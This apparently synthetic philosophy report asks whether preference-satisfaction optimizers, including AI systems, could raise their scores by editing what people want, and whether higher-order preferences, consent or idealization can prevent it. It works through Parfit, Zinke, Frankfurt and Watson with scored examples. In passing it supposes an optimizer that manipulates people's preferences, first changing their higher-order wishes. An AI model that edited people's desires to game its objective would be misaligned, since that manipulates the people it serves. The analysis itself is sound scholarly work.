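# Second-order preferences, consent and idealization as safeguards against desire editing

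## Changing what people want instead of giving it to them

On a preference-satisfaction view of welfare, also called a desire-fulfilment theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. This is one of the standard accounts of welfare, and part of its appeal is that nobody has to decide for other people what they ought to care about. But a want and the world can come to match because either one has changed, so someone who sets out to maximize satisfaction can leave the world as it is and change what people want.

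In this report, a desire edit is a deliberate change to what someone wants, where another agent makes the change or controls the process that makes it. An optimizer is any agent or system that picks its actions to maximize a score that depends on people's preferences. It could be a utilitarian official, an ambitious parent or an AI system. One proposed safeguard against unwelcome edits lets people's preferences about their own preferences decide which changes an optimizer may make. Versions of this idea appear in the philosophy of action, welfare theory, the ethics of consent and AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people actually want of them. The obvious worry is that an optimizer might edit people's preferences about their preferences too.

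### Two routes to the same score

The problem depends on what "satisfied" means. In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke counts a person's preference that something be so as satisfied if and only if it is so. The person need not feel satisfied or even find out. If Ann has a banana but wants an apple, someone can give her an apple or get her to prefer the banana, and either way her preference then matches what she has. If Ben is starving, someone can feed him or make him want to die. Preference utilitarianism, the doctrine that the right act is the one that maximizes overall preference satisfaction, is neutral between these two routes as Zinke states it, though most people who hold it have only in mind giving people what they want.

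Adding up fulfilled and unfulfilled desires can favour replacing a person's desire over satisfying it. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, calls a theory Summative if it assigns a positive number to every fulfilled desire and a negative number to every unfulfilled one, sized by the strength of the desire, and adds them up. If a person has one frustrated desire of strength *s*, and for simplicity fulfilment adds *s* and frustration subtracts *s*, the score starts at −*s*. Giving the person what he wants raises it to +*s*, while deleting the desire raises it only to zero. But an optimizer can also replace the desire with a new one, of strength *t*, for something that is already the case, which gives a score of +*t*. Because the optimizer chooses *t*, it can score higher than it would by satisfying the original desire if it makes the new desire stronger.

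Zinke takes this to its logical conclusion with a "preference adjustment machine", which deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and then creates maximally strong preferences for whatever happens to be true. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, the person passionately wants it to be even. Everyone plugged in gets the highest possible score, so on the bare maximizing view we ought to plug everyone in.

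Zinke considers satisfying people's actual preferences first and changing them only where satisfying them is impossible. But she doubts that a preference utilitarian can justify this rule. The obvious reasons for it are autonomy and being the author of one's own preferences, and preference utilitarianism doesn't count either one in its measure of welfare. Other theories of welfare can more easily accommodate such reasons. An Objective List theory counts some things as good or bad for people whether or not they want them, and Parfit's sample list of bad things includes being manipulated. Anyone who wants welfare to depend only on preferences has to base the protection against manipulation on the preferences themselves.

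### Refusing credit for new desires

Perhaps the mistake is giving the optimizer any credit for the desires it creates. In *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, Dietz (2023) distinguishes proactive from reactive desire satisfactionists. Proactive ones think that acquiring a new satisfied desire directly benefits a person, while reactive ones think that a person benefits only from the satisfaction of desires they already have.

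The best-known position on the reactive side is the philosopher Christoph Fehige's antifrustrationism. In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998), he argues that, other things equal, a satisfied preference and no preference are equally good, and a frustrated preference is worse than either. His slogan is that "we have obligations to make preferrers satisfied, but no obligations to make satisfied preferrers."

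| What the optimizer does about one frustrated desire of strength *s* | Summative score | Antifrustrationist score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −*s* | −*s* |
| Changes the world to fit the desire | +*s* | 0 |
| Deletes the desire | 0 | 0 |
| Replaces it with a satisfied desire of strength *t* | +*t* | 0 |

The scoring in the right-hand column removes the incentive to implant strong new wants, which was half the reason to use the preference adjustment machine, but it does nothing to discourage deleting existing ones. On the Summative scoring, removing a frustrated desire at least scored lower than fulfilling it. In the right-hand column the two score the same, so an optimizer with limited resources will choose whichever uses fewer.

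Antifrustrationism treats removing Ben's wish for food as equivalent to feeding him only if other things are equal. If he starves after the wish is removed, his other desires go unfulfilled, and those frustrations still count. To get as good an antifrustrationist score as if he had eaten, the optimizer also has to remove every other desire that his death would frustrate.

On a stricter reactive view, a person would benefit only from having a desire fulfilled, not from having one deleted. The optimizer would then get no credit for erasing Ben's wants. But curing a phobia would also benefit a person only if it fulfilled a desire they already had, such as a desire to be rid of the phobia.

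### The drug and the pill

Two thought experiments have shaped the discussion, and they are hard in different ways.

In the older one, Parfit offers to improve the life of someone who accepts a Summative theory by injecting them with an addictive drug. The person will then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire, the injection and its after-effects are neither pleasant nor painful in themselves, but the desire becomes very painful if it goes unmet for an hour. The person is guaranteed a lifetime supply of the drug, and their life otherwise goes on as before.

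Most people would turn this down, and would regret the addiction if they were given no choice. But their regret might be mild. They might dislike the thought of being addicted to anything and find it a nuisance to carry supplies around. Suppose, for illustration, that each morning's craving has strength 10 and the wish to be free of it has strength 3. If both are counted every day, satisfying the craving while frustrating the wish adds 7 to the Summative total each day for the rest of the person's life. Parfit finds it implausible that this is a benefit, and people who aren't hedonists can agree with him.

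We could ignore desires that a person would prefer not to have. This would be a form of laundering, which means removing or correcting some preferences before counting them. Parfit rejects this proposal because of what it implies about pain. Someone in great pain intensely wants not to be in that state, and would also prefer not to have that desire, because a state they did not dislike would not be painful. If unwanted desires do not count, the desire to be out of pain does not count, and it follows absurdly that great pain cannot be bad for the person who suffers it.

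I think the objection defeats this simple kind of laundering, but it doesn't rule out another use of the same attitude, which is using it to decide whether anyone may change the desire. A person in agony can want the agony to stop mattering to them, and welcome a drug that does this, while their desire to be out of pain still counts in full.

Parfit's preferred answer is to count only global preferences, meaning preferences about a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. The addict globally prefers not to be addicted, and has already taken the morning cravings into account in forming that preference, so the cravings are not counted again. Antifrustrationism implies the same verdict for a different reason. Satisfying the cravings adds nothing, and the unfulfilled wish to be free of them subtracts 3 a day.

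Both answers depend on the addict still minding. In *Desire Formation and Human Good* (2006), the philosopher Richard Arneson describes a case without that feature. He imagines himself married to Sam, committed to particular friends and family, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. Someone offers him a pill that will immediately and without hardship erase these desires and leave him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. The new desires are easy to satisfy, and he is assured that taking the pill will increase his lifetime total of desire satisfaction.

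After the pill nobody is left to complain. The new Arneson does not miss Sam. His global preferences have changed along with everything else, so an appeal to global preferences now has to choose between the ones he holds before and the ones he would hold after. Parfit discusses a milder conflict of this sort, in which a person would be glad of either of two evenings, one at a party and one at home with *King Lear*. If he would be mildly glad of the party and extremely glad of the play, the play gives him the better evening. That seems right for evenings. Apply it to the pill, however, and the verdict goes to whichever life its owner would prefer more strongly, which an optimizer can arrange by adjusting the dose. Antifrustrationism fares no better, since the old attachments are gone and a desire that no longer exists is not being frustrated. (One could insist that past desires still count,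 but that is an addition to the view.)

The political philosopher John Rawls had already criticized the kind of person who would find such a pill attractive. In *Social Unity and Primary Goods* (1982), he calls them "bare persons". They are ready to adopt any new convictions and aims, and to abandon attachments and loyalties, whenever doing so promises greater overall satisfaction. It is doubtful that such a person loves Sam at all, if they would always give Sam up for a more satisfying substitute.

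A determined maximizer can reply that some people do care more about being satisfied than about any particular spouse or hobby, and that there is nothing wrong with them. I find it hard to deny that the pill would be good for such a bare person, but this helps the maximizer less than it seems to. If the pill is good for the bare person because of what that person cares about, it is presumably bad for Arneson because of what Arneson cares about, and the size of the total doesn't decide either case.

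Another diagnosis is that a man with none of his old values is to that extent no longer the same man, so the pill replaces him instead of benefiting him. This has some force for total rewrites but much less for smaller ones, because people fall out of love without becoming someone else. A further diagnosis is that welfare before and after the pill can't be compared. But if so, as Arneson observes, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for the sake of a friend who swallowed such a pill by accident. We would also have no reason, for the friend's sake, to knock the pill out of his hand.

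### Edits that people are glad of

A flat ban on desire edits would forbid far too much, despite its appeal after these examples. A therapist who treats a fear of spiders changes what the patient wants, and so does a clinic that treats an addiction. Parfit mentions drugs after which people say that their sensations feel the same but that they no longer dislike them. We would call such a drug an effective painkiller, even though it works almost purely by editing a desire.

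Some edits add a desire instead of removing one. *Autonomy, Value, and Conditioned Desire* describes Hansel, who is too easily distracted at work. He wants to want to work while he is there, but that alone doesn't motivate him, so he has himself conditioned until it does. Hansel appears to be doing what self-governing people do when they plan their own characters, even though his method sounds sinister.

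Zinke adds two cases in which nobody has asked for a change of preferences. In the first, a teenager longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that lessons can't fix, and her parents might encourage her interest in painting or sport until the dream fades. In the second, a couple can afford only one honeymoon, and he wants the sea while she wants the mountains, so it would be better if one of them came to share the other's preference. These cases are less clear than Hansel's, partly because it is uncertain whether showing a teenager other things to enjoy edits her preferences or just introduces her to new options.

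A stranger with a syringe changes the same craving in the addict who seeks a cure and in the person Parfit proposes to inject. The two edits differ in what the person thinks about having the craving.

### The safeguard as a rule

A first-order preference is about anything other than one's own preferences, such as a preference for an apple, the mountains or another injection. A higher-order preference, which writers on AI alignment usually call a "meta-preference", is about one's own preferences. Hansel's wish to want to work is a second-order preference because it is about a first-order one, and in principle there can be third-order preferences and so on. A person endorses a desire when they approve of it from this higher standpoint. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made such a hierarchy central to his account of what a person is.

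The safeguard allows an agent to edit a person's desires only if that person's higher-order preferences favour the edit.

The rule has to refer to the preferences the person holds before the edit, since Arneson would be content with the pill afterwards. It states only a necessary condition, so an edit that somebody welcomes may still be wrong because of what it does to others. Taken literally, it also forbids an edit when the person has no view about it. This is a demanding default, because small children have few opinions about their own future tastes, and raising them consists largely of forming those tastes. A laxer rule would permit any edit the person does not oppose, but then an optimizer could freely change every desire the person has never thought about, which for most people is most of their desires.

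A safeguard based on "higher-order preferences" can take several forms. Imagine a man who is terrified of flying and wants to stay terrified because he believes that airliners crash every week. The actual version of the rule counts his preferences as they stand, so the fear stays. The idealized version counts what he would prefer under better conditions, such as full information and a calm mind. He would then presumably be glad to lose the fear, so the edit may go ahead. The consent version depends on whether he has agreed to treatment, which may not match what he wants. He might agree to please his wife while still wanting to keep the fear, or he might come to want it gone without anyone having asked him.

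Whichever version is used, a higher-order preference can act either as a veto, which forbids an edit outright, or as a weight, which is added to the sum with everything else. In Parfit's example, the wish not to be addicted was included as a weight in the Summative total and was outweighed, 3 against 10. A veto would have forbidden the addiction however many mornings lay ahead. But a veto also means that a passing whim about one's own tastes can block an edit that would do a great deal of good.

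We can judge each version of the safeguard by three tests, which conflict with one another. First, it should block bad edits. The pill tests this better than the drug does, because the pill's victim never regrets the edit. Second, it should allow good edits, including Hansel's conditioning and the removal of a phobia, preferably without a special exemption for teaching children to like vegetables. Third, it should check something that the optimizer cannot influence. The relocation objection is that a safeguard fails this third test because the manipulation moves to the higher-order preferences, idealizing procedure or consent on which the safeguard relies. Zinke bluntly makes this objection to the actual version, pointing out that someone who wants to change a protected preference can first change the preference that protects it.

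## Second-order desires: wanting to have the desires one has

If we want to use people's preferences about their own preferences to decide which edits an optimizer may make, we need to know what such preferences are and why they should take priority over a craving or a fear. The classic account is Harry Frankfurt's essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), which Gary Watson reprinted in *Free Will* (1982). Frankfurt wanted to know what distinguishes persons from other creatures with both minds and bodies, and he found the difference in the structure of the will. He wasn't writing about people who edit other people's desires.

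### Having a desire and being moved by it

Frankfurt writes of first- and second-order desires rather than preferences, and he uses "desire" broadly. People can want something without feeling any urge towards it, and they can be wrong about what they want. He applies this to second-order desires too, so people asked what they would like to want may give a sincere but mistaken answer.

Many desires never lead to action. Frankfurt reserves the word "will" for a desire that moves a person all the way to action, or would if the person acted. If a dieter longs for cake but leaves it on the plate, her desire for cake is not her will.

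Frankfurt then imagines a physician who treats narcotics addicts and thinks he could help them more if he knew what their craving was like. The physician wants to crave the drug but not to take it, and he may sensibly make sure that he can't take it if the craving comes. His desire to have the craving is a second-order desire, but it isn't what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition, which is a desire that a particular first-order desire be the one that moves one to act.

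Frankfurt adds that, some odd cases aside, people can have second-order volitions only about desires they already have. A man who wants his desire to concentrate on his work to move him must already want to concentrate, at least a little. A permission rule that counted only volitions could therefore never authorize anyone to give a person a wholly new desire. Under this rule, Hansel, who had himself conditioned to want to work, would have needed some desire to work beforehand. But a rule that ignored volitions would be dangerous, because an editor could then grant the physician's wish with a craving strong enough to make him take the drug. An editor has to find out both whether a person wants to have a desire and whether he wants to act on it.

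### Three addicts

Frankfurt's best-known examples are three addicts with the same irresistible physical addiction. The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to determine what he does, but the craving always prevails. Because he has sided with one desire against the other, he can intelligibly say that the craving moves him against his will, even though it is his own. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would do what he could to restore the craving if it began to fade.

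Frankfurt calls anyone without second-order volitions a "wanton". The wanton addict doesn't care which of his desires moves him. He need not be stupid or impulsive, and may plan carefully how to get the drug, but he never considers whether he wants to have the will he has.

Under the safeguard's permission rule, the three cases come out as follows.

| | May an editor remove the craving? | May an editor strengthen it? |
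|---|---|---|
| Unwilling addict | Yes | No |
| Willing addict | No | Only if he would like it stronger |
| Wanton addict | No, because he has no view | No, because he has no view |

The rule works best for the unwilling addict. It allows a clinic to remove his craving and forbids a dealer to strengthen it, even if the dealer could guarantee to satisfy the stronger craving every day. Most people want that verdict about Parfit's addictive drug. But the addict's second-order volition is only about which desire he acts on. An editor could satisfy it by weakening the craving, or by leaving the craving alone and strengthening the wish to refrain until he always acts on it. The second method produces a man who craves the drug every day and never takes it. He might be content with that or might want the craving gone, and the editor can't tell which from his second-order volition.

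The rule just as clearly forbids curing the willing addict, though fewer people will like that result. It protects Arneson's love for Sam against the pill only because Arneson approves of loving Sam, and the willing addict approves of his craving just as firmly. Anyone who wants to protect the marriage but not the addiction has to identify a difference other than endorsement. One candidate is the harm the drug does. Another is how the addict came to approve of his craving, although Frankfurt holds a willing addict fully responsible for taking the drug even if someone else deliberately addicted him.

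The wanton addict has no preference about which of his desires should prevail. Like the unwilling addict, he may want both to take the drug and to refrain. But his wish to refrain is only a desire about the drug, so a doctor can't treat it as permission for a cure. If the rule requires his approval, the doctor must leave him addicted. If it requires only that he not object, the doctor may cure him, but the dealer may also make his addiction worse.

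His situation isn't rare. Frankfurt counts all non-human animals with desires and all very young children as wantons, and he thinks adults act wantonly more or less often. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare question whether an adult with no second-order volitions would really fail to be a person, and Frankfurt admits that his usage is somewhat arbitrary. A defender of the safeguard can leave that question open, because the rule depends only on how often people have no opinion about their own desires.

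A person's second-order desires can also conflict. Imagine a surgeon who wants to lose her ambition, because it keeps her from her children, and also wants to keep it, because it made her good at her job. Frankfurt thinks that a person who leaves such a conflict unresolved is in danger of having no second-order volition at all. In severe cases she can't act, or her desires move her while she looks on like a bystander. If each of her higher-order preferences has a veto, no editor may strengthen or weaken her ambition. If they are only weights, the editor adds up their strengths, which is the method by which the cravings of Parfit's addict outweighed his wish not to have them. A third-order preference might break the tie, since she may want the wish that favours her children to be the stronger one, but it isn't obvious why a third-order preference should have that authority.

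### One more desire in the contest

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, argues that this difficulty runs through the whole hierarchy. His objection goes roughly like this:

1. On Frankfurt's account, a person identifies with one desire rather than another by having a higher-order volition in its favour. This is what makes the favoured desire more truly the person's own.
2. A second-order volition is itself simply a desire.
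3. Adding a desire to a conflict increases the number of contenders. It doesn't give any of them a special place.
4. A person may not care which of their second-order desires wins, and would then be a wanton about those desires.
5. The same thing can happen at the third order and at every order above it.
6. So the order of a desire cannot explain why it should count as the person's own.

Frankfurt can hardly reject the second premise, because he writes in a footnote that second-order volitions express evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences. He adds that people may form them capriciously, with no serious thought about what is at stake.

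The third premise is easier to resist. The unwilling addict's craving is about a drug and his wish is about the craving, so perhaps the wish has authority over the craving rather than competing with it. But the wish can move him to flush his supply down the toilet, just as the craving can move him to buy more. The two do compete for control of what he does, and if the wish should win, something other than its subject matter has to explain why.

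Watson's argument matters for the choice between giving higher-order preferences a veto and giving them a weight. If a higher-order preference is only one more desire, it naturally goes into the sum with the others, where a strong enough craving will outweigh it. A veto requires special authority, and Watson argues that a desire can't get this authority just from being higher-order. One could instead defend the veto as similar to a homeowner's right to keep strangers out, which doesn't depend on the homeowner having deep or well-considered reasons. That defence is sensible, but it rests on a right to refuse and hardly at all on the hierarchy of desires.

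Suppose a second-order desire has authority only if the person also endorses it. That endorsement is a third-order desire, which needs endorsement too, and so on without end. No one has infinitely many levels of desire, so on this view no one's desires would have authority.

### Ways to end the regress

Frankfurt anticipated the regress. He wrote in 1971 that the series of orders has no theoretical limit, and that perhaps only common sense and fatigue keep a person from obsessively forming desires of ever higher orders. But he thought a person could end the series non-arbitrarily. When someone identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. For example, a man who wants without reservation to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work can properly say that no further question about this volition arises.

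Watson replied that this is arbitrary if it just means refusing to consider desires of any higher order. If it means more, the explanation rests on commitment rather than on the hierarchy of desires. People can also commit themselves directly to courses of action, without second-order desires.

An editor could make someone stop asking questions by exhausting them or making them dogmatic. Frankfurt can fairly object that neither is a commitment, because a commitment is something the person makes. But that objection doesn't protect anyone from an editor who gives a person the inclinations that lead them to commit sincerely. That person really does decide, and has no further doubts.

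Frankfurt's second attempt came in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987). As Peeters recounts in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (2016), Frankfurt conceded that his talk of decisive commitment had been obscure but denied that it was arbitrary. He compared evaluating one's desires to checking a sum. Someone can always add up a column of figures again, but stopping isn't arbitrary once the results agree and there is no reason to expect a different one. Likewise, a person can stop evaluating their desires when they find no conflict or doubt, and deciding on a desire at that point makes it fully their own. A wholehearted person has no unresolved conflict about where they stand, though they may still feel unwanted desires that they don't identify with. Frankfurt seems to require confidence that further checks would agree. Another set of notes from MIT OpenCourseWare questions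 this, since a person might settle on an answer without being sure they will never reopen it.

The comparison with arithmetic makes it seem reasonable to stop checking, but repeated checks of a desire can agree for the wrong reason. A column of figures has a correct total that doesn't depend on who adds it up, so agreement between checks is evidence that the total is right. When people check whether they really want to want something, they consult their own other attitudes. An editor who has adjusted those attitudes can make every check agree, much as a calculator with a faulty key gives the same wrong total every time.

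Another, cruder method is to delete the unwilling addict's wish to be free of the drug, along with whatever would bring that wish back. This removes the conflict, and with a little added enthusiasm he becomes a willing addict. *It's Easy Being Free* describes an agent who could, with enough therapy, bring the desires she acts on into line with the ones she wants to act on. An editor can produce the same agreement by changing which desires she wants to act on. The permission rule forbids this if she is against it beforehand, but the agreement between her desires afterwards doesn't show which method the editor used.

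Harmony is probably not always worth having, either. Peeters reports an objection by the philosopher David Velleman based on Freud's patient the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father but acknowledged only the love and repressed the hatred. Velleman thinks the Rat Man became ill because he tried to disown one of his emotions, which looks a lot like Frankfurt's cure for ambivalence. Frankfurt answered that repression hides a desire from consciousness, while someone who rejects a desire in his sense can remain fully aware of it. This seems right about repression, but it doesn't show that rejecting half of one's feelings is healthy. Feldman and Hazlett's *In Defense of Ambivalence* argues more generally that ambivalence sometimes contributes to wellbeing. If so, an editor who resolves the surgeon's conflict about her ambition may leave her worse off, whichever desire prevails.

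By *The Faintest Passion* (1992), Frankfurt had come to think that identification rests on satisfaction, which is less active than a decision. He defined satisfaction as "a state of the entire psychic system" in which the person has no tendency to change the system's condition. A satisfied person need not think their condition is the best possible and might accept a change, but has no interest in bringing one about.

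Satisfaction in this sense ends the regress because it is only the absence of a wish for change. If it required an attitude of approval, we could ask whether the person was satisfied with that attitude, and then with the next. But several other conditions look much like satisfaction. Velleman points out that a depressed person may also lack any will to change, and Peeters thinks satisfaction comes very close to a wanton's indifference. Frankfurt answers that the satisfied person's lack of interest in change is reflective, because it comes from some awareness of their own state. Peeters finds it hard to see how an absence can be reflective when, on Frankfurt's own account, the person doesn't have to do anything.

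Rostbøll, in *Freedom as Satisfaction*, traces the problem to an ambiguity in Frankfurt's 1971 essay. Frankfurt sometimes treats a free will as one that the person could have made different, and sometimes as one that the person is satisfied with. The willing addict's will is free only in the second sense, since he has the will he wants but couldn't have had another. The difference matters for a safeguard because an editor can make people content with their desires without giving them any power to change those desires.

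Satisfaction is also the easiest of the states Frankfurt names for an editor to bring about. A commitment or a decision is something a person does, so an editor has to get the person to do it. Removing restlessness may be enough to produce satisfaction, and a sedative can do that. Frankfurt could exclude the sedated person as insufficiently reflective. He would have more trouble excluding someone who reflects with a clear head but finds nothing to change because an editor has removed every attitude that would have led them to object. He had already accepted in 1971 that some other agency might be responsible for a person's having a free will.

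### Valuing, and misplaced shame

Watson thinks the important distinction is between desiring something and valuing it, that is, judging it good or worthwhile. He gives the example of a squash player who is losing humiliatingly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player sees no value at all in doing this, not even a little that other considerations outweigh, but he wants to do it anyway.

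In Watson's account, a person's values are the principles and ends that they would, in a cool moment and without self-deception, say define a good and defensible life. People act freely when their values move them to act. Watson also reverses Frankfurt's order of explanation. People deciding what to do usually start by asking which course of action is most worth pursuing, rather than which of their desires they want to act on. If they conclude that they should finish their work, their reasons for finishing it are also reasons to want their desire to work to prevail. The second-order volition follows from that judgement, which gives it whatever authority it has.

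Watson's distinction between desiring something and valuing it gives us a more precise way to judge deletions. He argues that if people see no value in what they desire, the desire may still give them a reason to act, because frustration is unpleasant and gets in the way of other things. But that is only a reason to get rid of the desire, and a tranquilizer or a cold shower would do that as well as satisfying it. When people value what they desire, they have a reason to get it, not just to stop wanting it. Watson adds that people can also value an appetite itself. Many of us would feel that we had lost something if an editor permanently removed our hunger and fed us tasteless capsules, even though no desire for food would go unmet. Antifrustrationism alone implies that nothing is lost in this case, whereas someone who values dining can explain the loss.

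Watson's account also has a better answer to the regress. People can reject some of their values from the standpoint of their other values, but they can't step back from all of them at once, because they would have no standpoint left from which to judge. This doesn't show that their values are safe from an editor. In the introduction to the 1982 anthology, Watson suggests that the conditioned citizens of *Brave New World* might have effective second-order volitions, and he concedes that the problem affects his own theory as much as Frankfurt's. Valuing also doesn't cover everything people willingly identify with, since someone can be entirely happy to spend the evening on a television programme they think is worthless.

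Comparing the two accounts is most useful when a higher-order desire seems to be the worse guide. Watson mentions people who still have the inhibitions of a puritan upbringing but now judge sexual pleasure worthwhile. Suppose that one of them, whenever the guilt returns, wishes she had no sexual desires at all. If this is her only second-order preference about those desires, the permission rule lets an editor remove them. On Watson's view, the wish is left over from her upbringing and conflicts with her own judgement, and if an editor removes anything, it should be the guilt. Watson's answer is surely better, but a rule based only on the order of her desires can't produce it.

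Watson's other example is harder. A man believes that his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil. Unlike a celibate who values sex but gives it up for a life he considers better, this man sees nothing in favour of sex, and his values agree with his shame. His second-order desires and his considered judgement both support an editor who offers to remove his inclinations, but neither supports one who offers to relieve his shame, since he thinks he ought to be ashamed.

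Most of us would probably think the second editor was offering him something better. But to justify this we have to appeal to something outside his present attitudes, such as the fact that his inclinations are not the devil's work, or that he would probably never have been ashamed of them if nobody had taught him to be. A defender of the actual version can reply that the people who taught him also believed they were correcting his desires for his own good.

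## Why higher-order preferences can be changed first

The people who taught that man to be ashamed changed how he judged his own desires, and he then judged every offer of help by what they had taught him. They may not have planned this. An optimizer could do the same thing deliberately, by first changing how people feel about their desires and then changing the desires. Zinke proposes this same order. She supports desire edits, so she has to answer the objection that people want to keep the preferences they have.

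### The objection and Zinke's reply

Zinke arranges preferences in a hierarchy, in which a preference of order *n* + 1 can only be about preferences of order *n* or lower. The objection to desire editing is that many people want others to leave some of their preferences alone. Ann, the teenager with the terrible voice, wants to be a pop star and also wants nobody to change that. Zinke herself very strongly prefers that no neuroscientist change her preference not to commit suicide today. Editing such a preference frustrates the higher-order preference that it be left alone, so the edit will usually lower total preference satisfaction.

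Zinke replies that the editor can change the highest-order preference first. Once the editor has changed Ann's wish that nobody touch her dream, Ann has no preference against changing the dream itself. If she also has a preference that protects that wish, the editor starts with that one. If the hierarchy has no top, the editor changes all the relevant preferences simultaneously. Zinke admits that this would be demanding in practice, but she doesn't think the difficulty counts against her view, because she is ranking outcomes, not giving instructions.

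An endless hierarchy of preferences may be easier to edit than it sounds, because nobody holds infinitely many separate preferences about their own preferences. If Ann has an endless series of implicit ones, they presumably all come from a single trait, such as a dislike of interference, and an editor who removes the trait removes the whole series. It is harder to compare how well her preferences are satisfied before and after the edit. If every protective preference has the same strength and all are satisfied, the total satisfaction before the edit is infinite. If an equally long series of satisfied preferences replaces them, the total afterwards is infinite too, so the two can't be compared. If the strengths shrink fast enough from one level to the next, the totals are finite and can be compared. For example, 20, 10, 5 and so on add up to 40.

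The reply also applies to Zinke's preference adjustment machine. A protective preference keeps nobody out of it, because the machine can replace that preference along with the rest. The machine makes people want whatever is the case, so everyone who is plugged in will passionately want to be. Other people's objections don't help either. Zinke sets aside what Ann's parents might prefer about Ann's preferences, but the machine changes the parents' preferences too.

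Zinke finds this outcome counterintuitive and doesn't try to explain the intuition away. She adds that it persists even if the machine may only alter the content of existing preferences, not create new ones. If her reply is right, we can't use higher-order preferences to distinguish the machine's influence from that of parents who interest their daughter in painting.

### Ann's score

Suppose Ann's wish to be a pop star has strength 10 and is frustrated, while her wish that nobody change it has strength 20 and is satisfied. If her score is satisfied strength minus frustrated strength, she starts at 20 − 10 = +10.

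If an editor replaces only Ann's wish to be a pop star, giving her an equally strong wish to paint that she can easily satisfy, the new wish adds 10 and the frustrated protective wish subtracts 20. The total is −10, so the objection works as intended against this edit.

But the editor could first replace the protective wish with a satisfied one of strength 20, such as a wish that nobody put her off painting. Replacing the pop-star wish as before would then bring the total to 20 + 10 = +30. Ann would have had the same score if she had become a pop star and kept both original wishes.

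The result depends on which preferences go into the sum.

| What the editor does | Only preferences Ann holds now count | Removed preferences count as well | Removed preferences count, created ones earn nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Replaces only the pop-star wish | −10 | −20 | −30 |
| Replaces both, with a new higher-order wish of 20 | +30 | 0 | −30 |
| Replaces both, with a new higher-order wish of 40 | +50 | +20 | −30 |

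If Ann's original preferences still count after their removal, they contribute −30 to the score of the double edit. With a new higher-order wish of strength 20, the double edit scores 0 and loses to leaving her alone. With a wish of strength 40, it scores +20 and wins. In general, the double edit wins whenever the created preferences have a combined strength above 40, and the editor chooses their strength. Counting removed preferences therefore means the editor has to create stronger new ones, but it doesn't stop the edit from winning. The scoring in the right-hand column does, because the strength of the new preferences doesn't affect the score.

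Refusing credit for created preferences is not enough. If removed preferences also drop out of the sum, the double edit scores 0 and loses only because Ann's satisfied protective wish adds 20 to the score for leaving her alone. Antifrustrationism gives no points for satisfied wishes, so it scores Ann at −10 if the editor leaves her alone and at 0 if the editor deletes both wishes. It therefore favours deleting them.

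### What the reply assumes

Zinke's reply works as a way to raise the score if we grant her four things:

1. A preference counts only while the person holds it.
2. Removing a preference does not frustrate it.
3. Satisfying a newly created preference counts just as much as satisfying an old one.
4. Preferences form a strict order, so no preference protects itself.

On Zinke's definition, whether a desire is satisfied depends only on whether what the person wanted is true. This is a problem for the claim that removal frustrates nothing. Ann might want nobody to change her dream *as long as she minds*, or she might want nobody *ever* to change it. If she wants nobody ever to change it and someone later does, her desire was unsatisfied all along, even while she still had it. Deleting the protective wish first only ensures that she won't be upset. To avoid this problem, a defender of the claim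 has to add that a desire and its object must exist at the same time.

Parfit (1984) gives a reason to resist that addition in *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*, the appendix to *Reasons and Persons* that contains the addictive drug example. He imagines a parent whose mistakes ruin his children's lives, but only after he has died. If asked, the parent would have said that he wanted to have been a successful parent even after his death. Parfit argues that anyone who counts people's desires about their own lives should therefore accept that the later failure made the parent's life worse. Ann could likewise say that she wants people to leave her dream alone even after someone has made her stop minding.

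The two cases are not quite alike, since the edited Ann acquires new desires and the dead parent doesn't. We also don't think a man of forty is worse off for never having driven the trains he longed to drive at six. But some desires are conditional on their own persistence and others aren't, which explains the difference fairly well. Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, notes that Parfit's wish for a sick stranger to recover isn't conditional in this way. A wish not to be brainwashed looks unconditional too, since it would be strange to want this only for as long as one still minded being brainwashed.

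Suppose, then, that Ann's pop-star wish stops counting once it is removed, but her protective wish still counts. The double edit gains 30 for the new preferences and loses 20 for violating the protective one, for a total of +10. Leaving her alone also scores +10, so an editor can make the double edit score higher by making her a little keener on painting.

The assumption of a strict order excludes a kind of preference that is probably common. In a footnote, Zinke considers the preference that nobody interfere with this very preference, and the more general preference that nobody interfere with any of one's preferences, including this one. Neither fits into the hierarchy, because each refers to itself. Some self-referential preferences are paradoxical. For instance, a preference for its own frustration would be satisfied exactly when it was not. A preference against interference is not paradoxical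 in this way, and people who don't want others to interfere with their preferences rarely make an exception for that preference itself.

Zinke concedes that nobody can change a self-protecting preference without violating it, but she answers that satisfying all the other preferences may outweigh this one violation. She is right if the preference is a weight to be added to the others. If Ann's protective wish is self-protecting in this way, the sum is the same as before. But the concession weakens Zinke's account of the ordinary case. She counts the self-protecting preference as violated even though it no longer exists once the editor has finished. She could say that it is violated only during the procedure, while some of it remains, but then a quick editor does almost no wrong. If the violation is more serious than that, a preference can be violated by the very act that removes it. It is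 then hard to see why Ann's ordinary protective wish should stop mattering just before the editor does what she wished nobody would do.

The remaining question, which separates proactive theories of welfare from reactive ones, is whether satisfying a newly created desire counts as a benefit. Dietz collects evidence on each side. Against counting it, he cites Fehige's example in which someone paints the tree nearest Sydney Opera House red, then gives Kate a pill that makes her wish it were red. It is hard to believe that this does Kate a favour. Dietz also quotes the philosopher Connie Rosati on people who come to care about things through hypnosis or indoctrination. She argues that these things do not suit them, because someone has changed the people to fit the things.

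On the other side, we do seem to benefit a friend by introducing them to a dish or a hobby that they come to love. Dietz adds that a newborn, a carefree teenager and a heartbroken lover may have few desires about the distant future, but a good life would still benefit them, mostly by satisfying desires they don't yet have. A created desire is also hard to discount once it exists. If a hypnotist makes a woman want a copy of *The Song of Roland*, the hypnosis may have done her no good, but giving her the book now does. A reactive theorist has to explain how the desire can count in favor of giving her the book but not in favor of the hypnosis.

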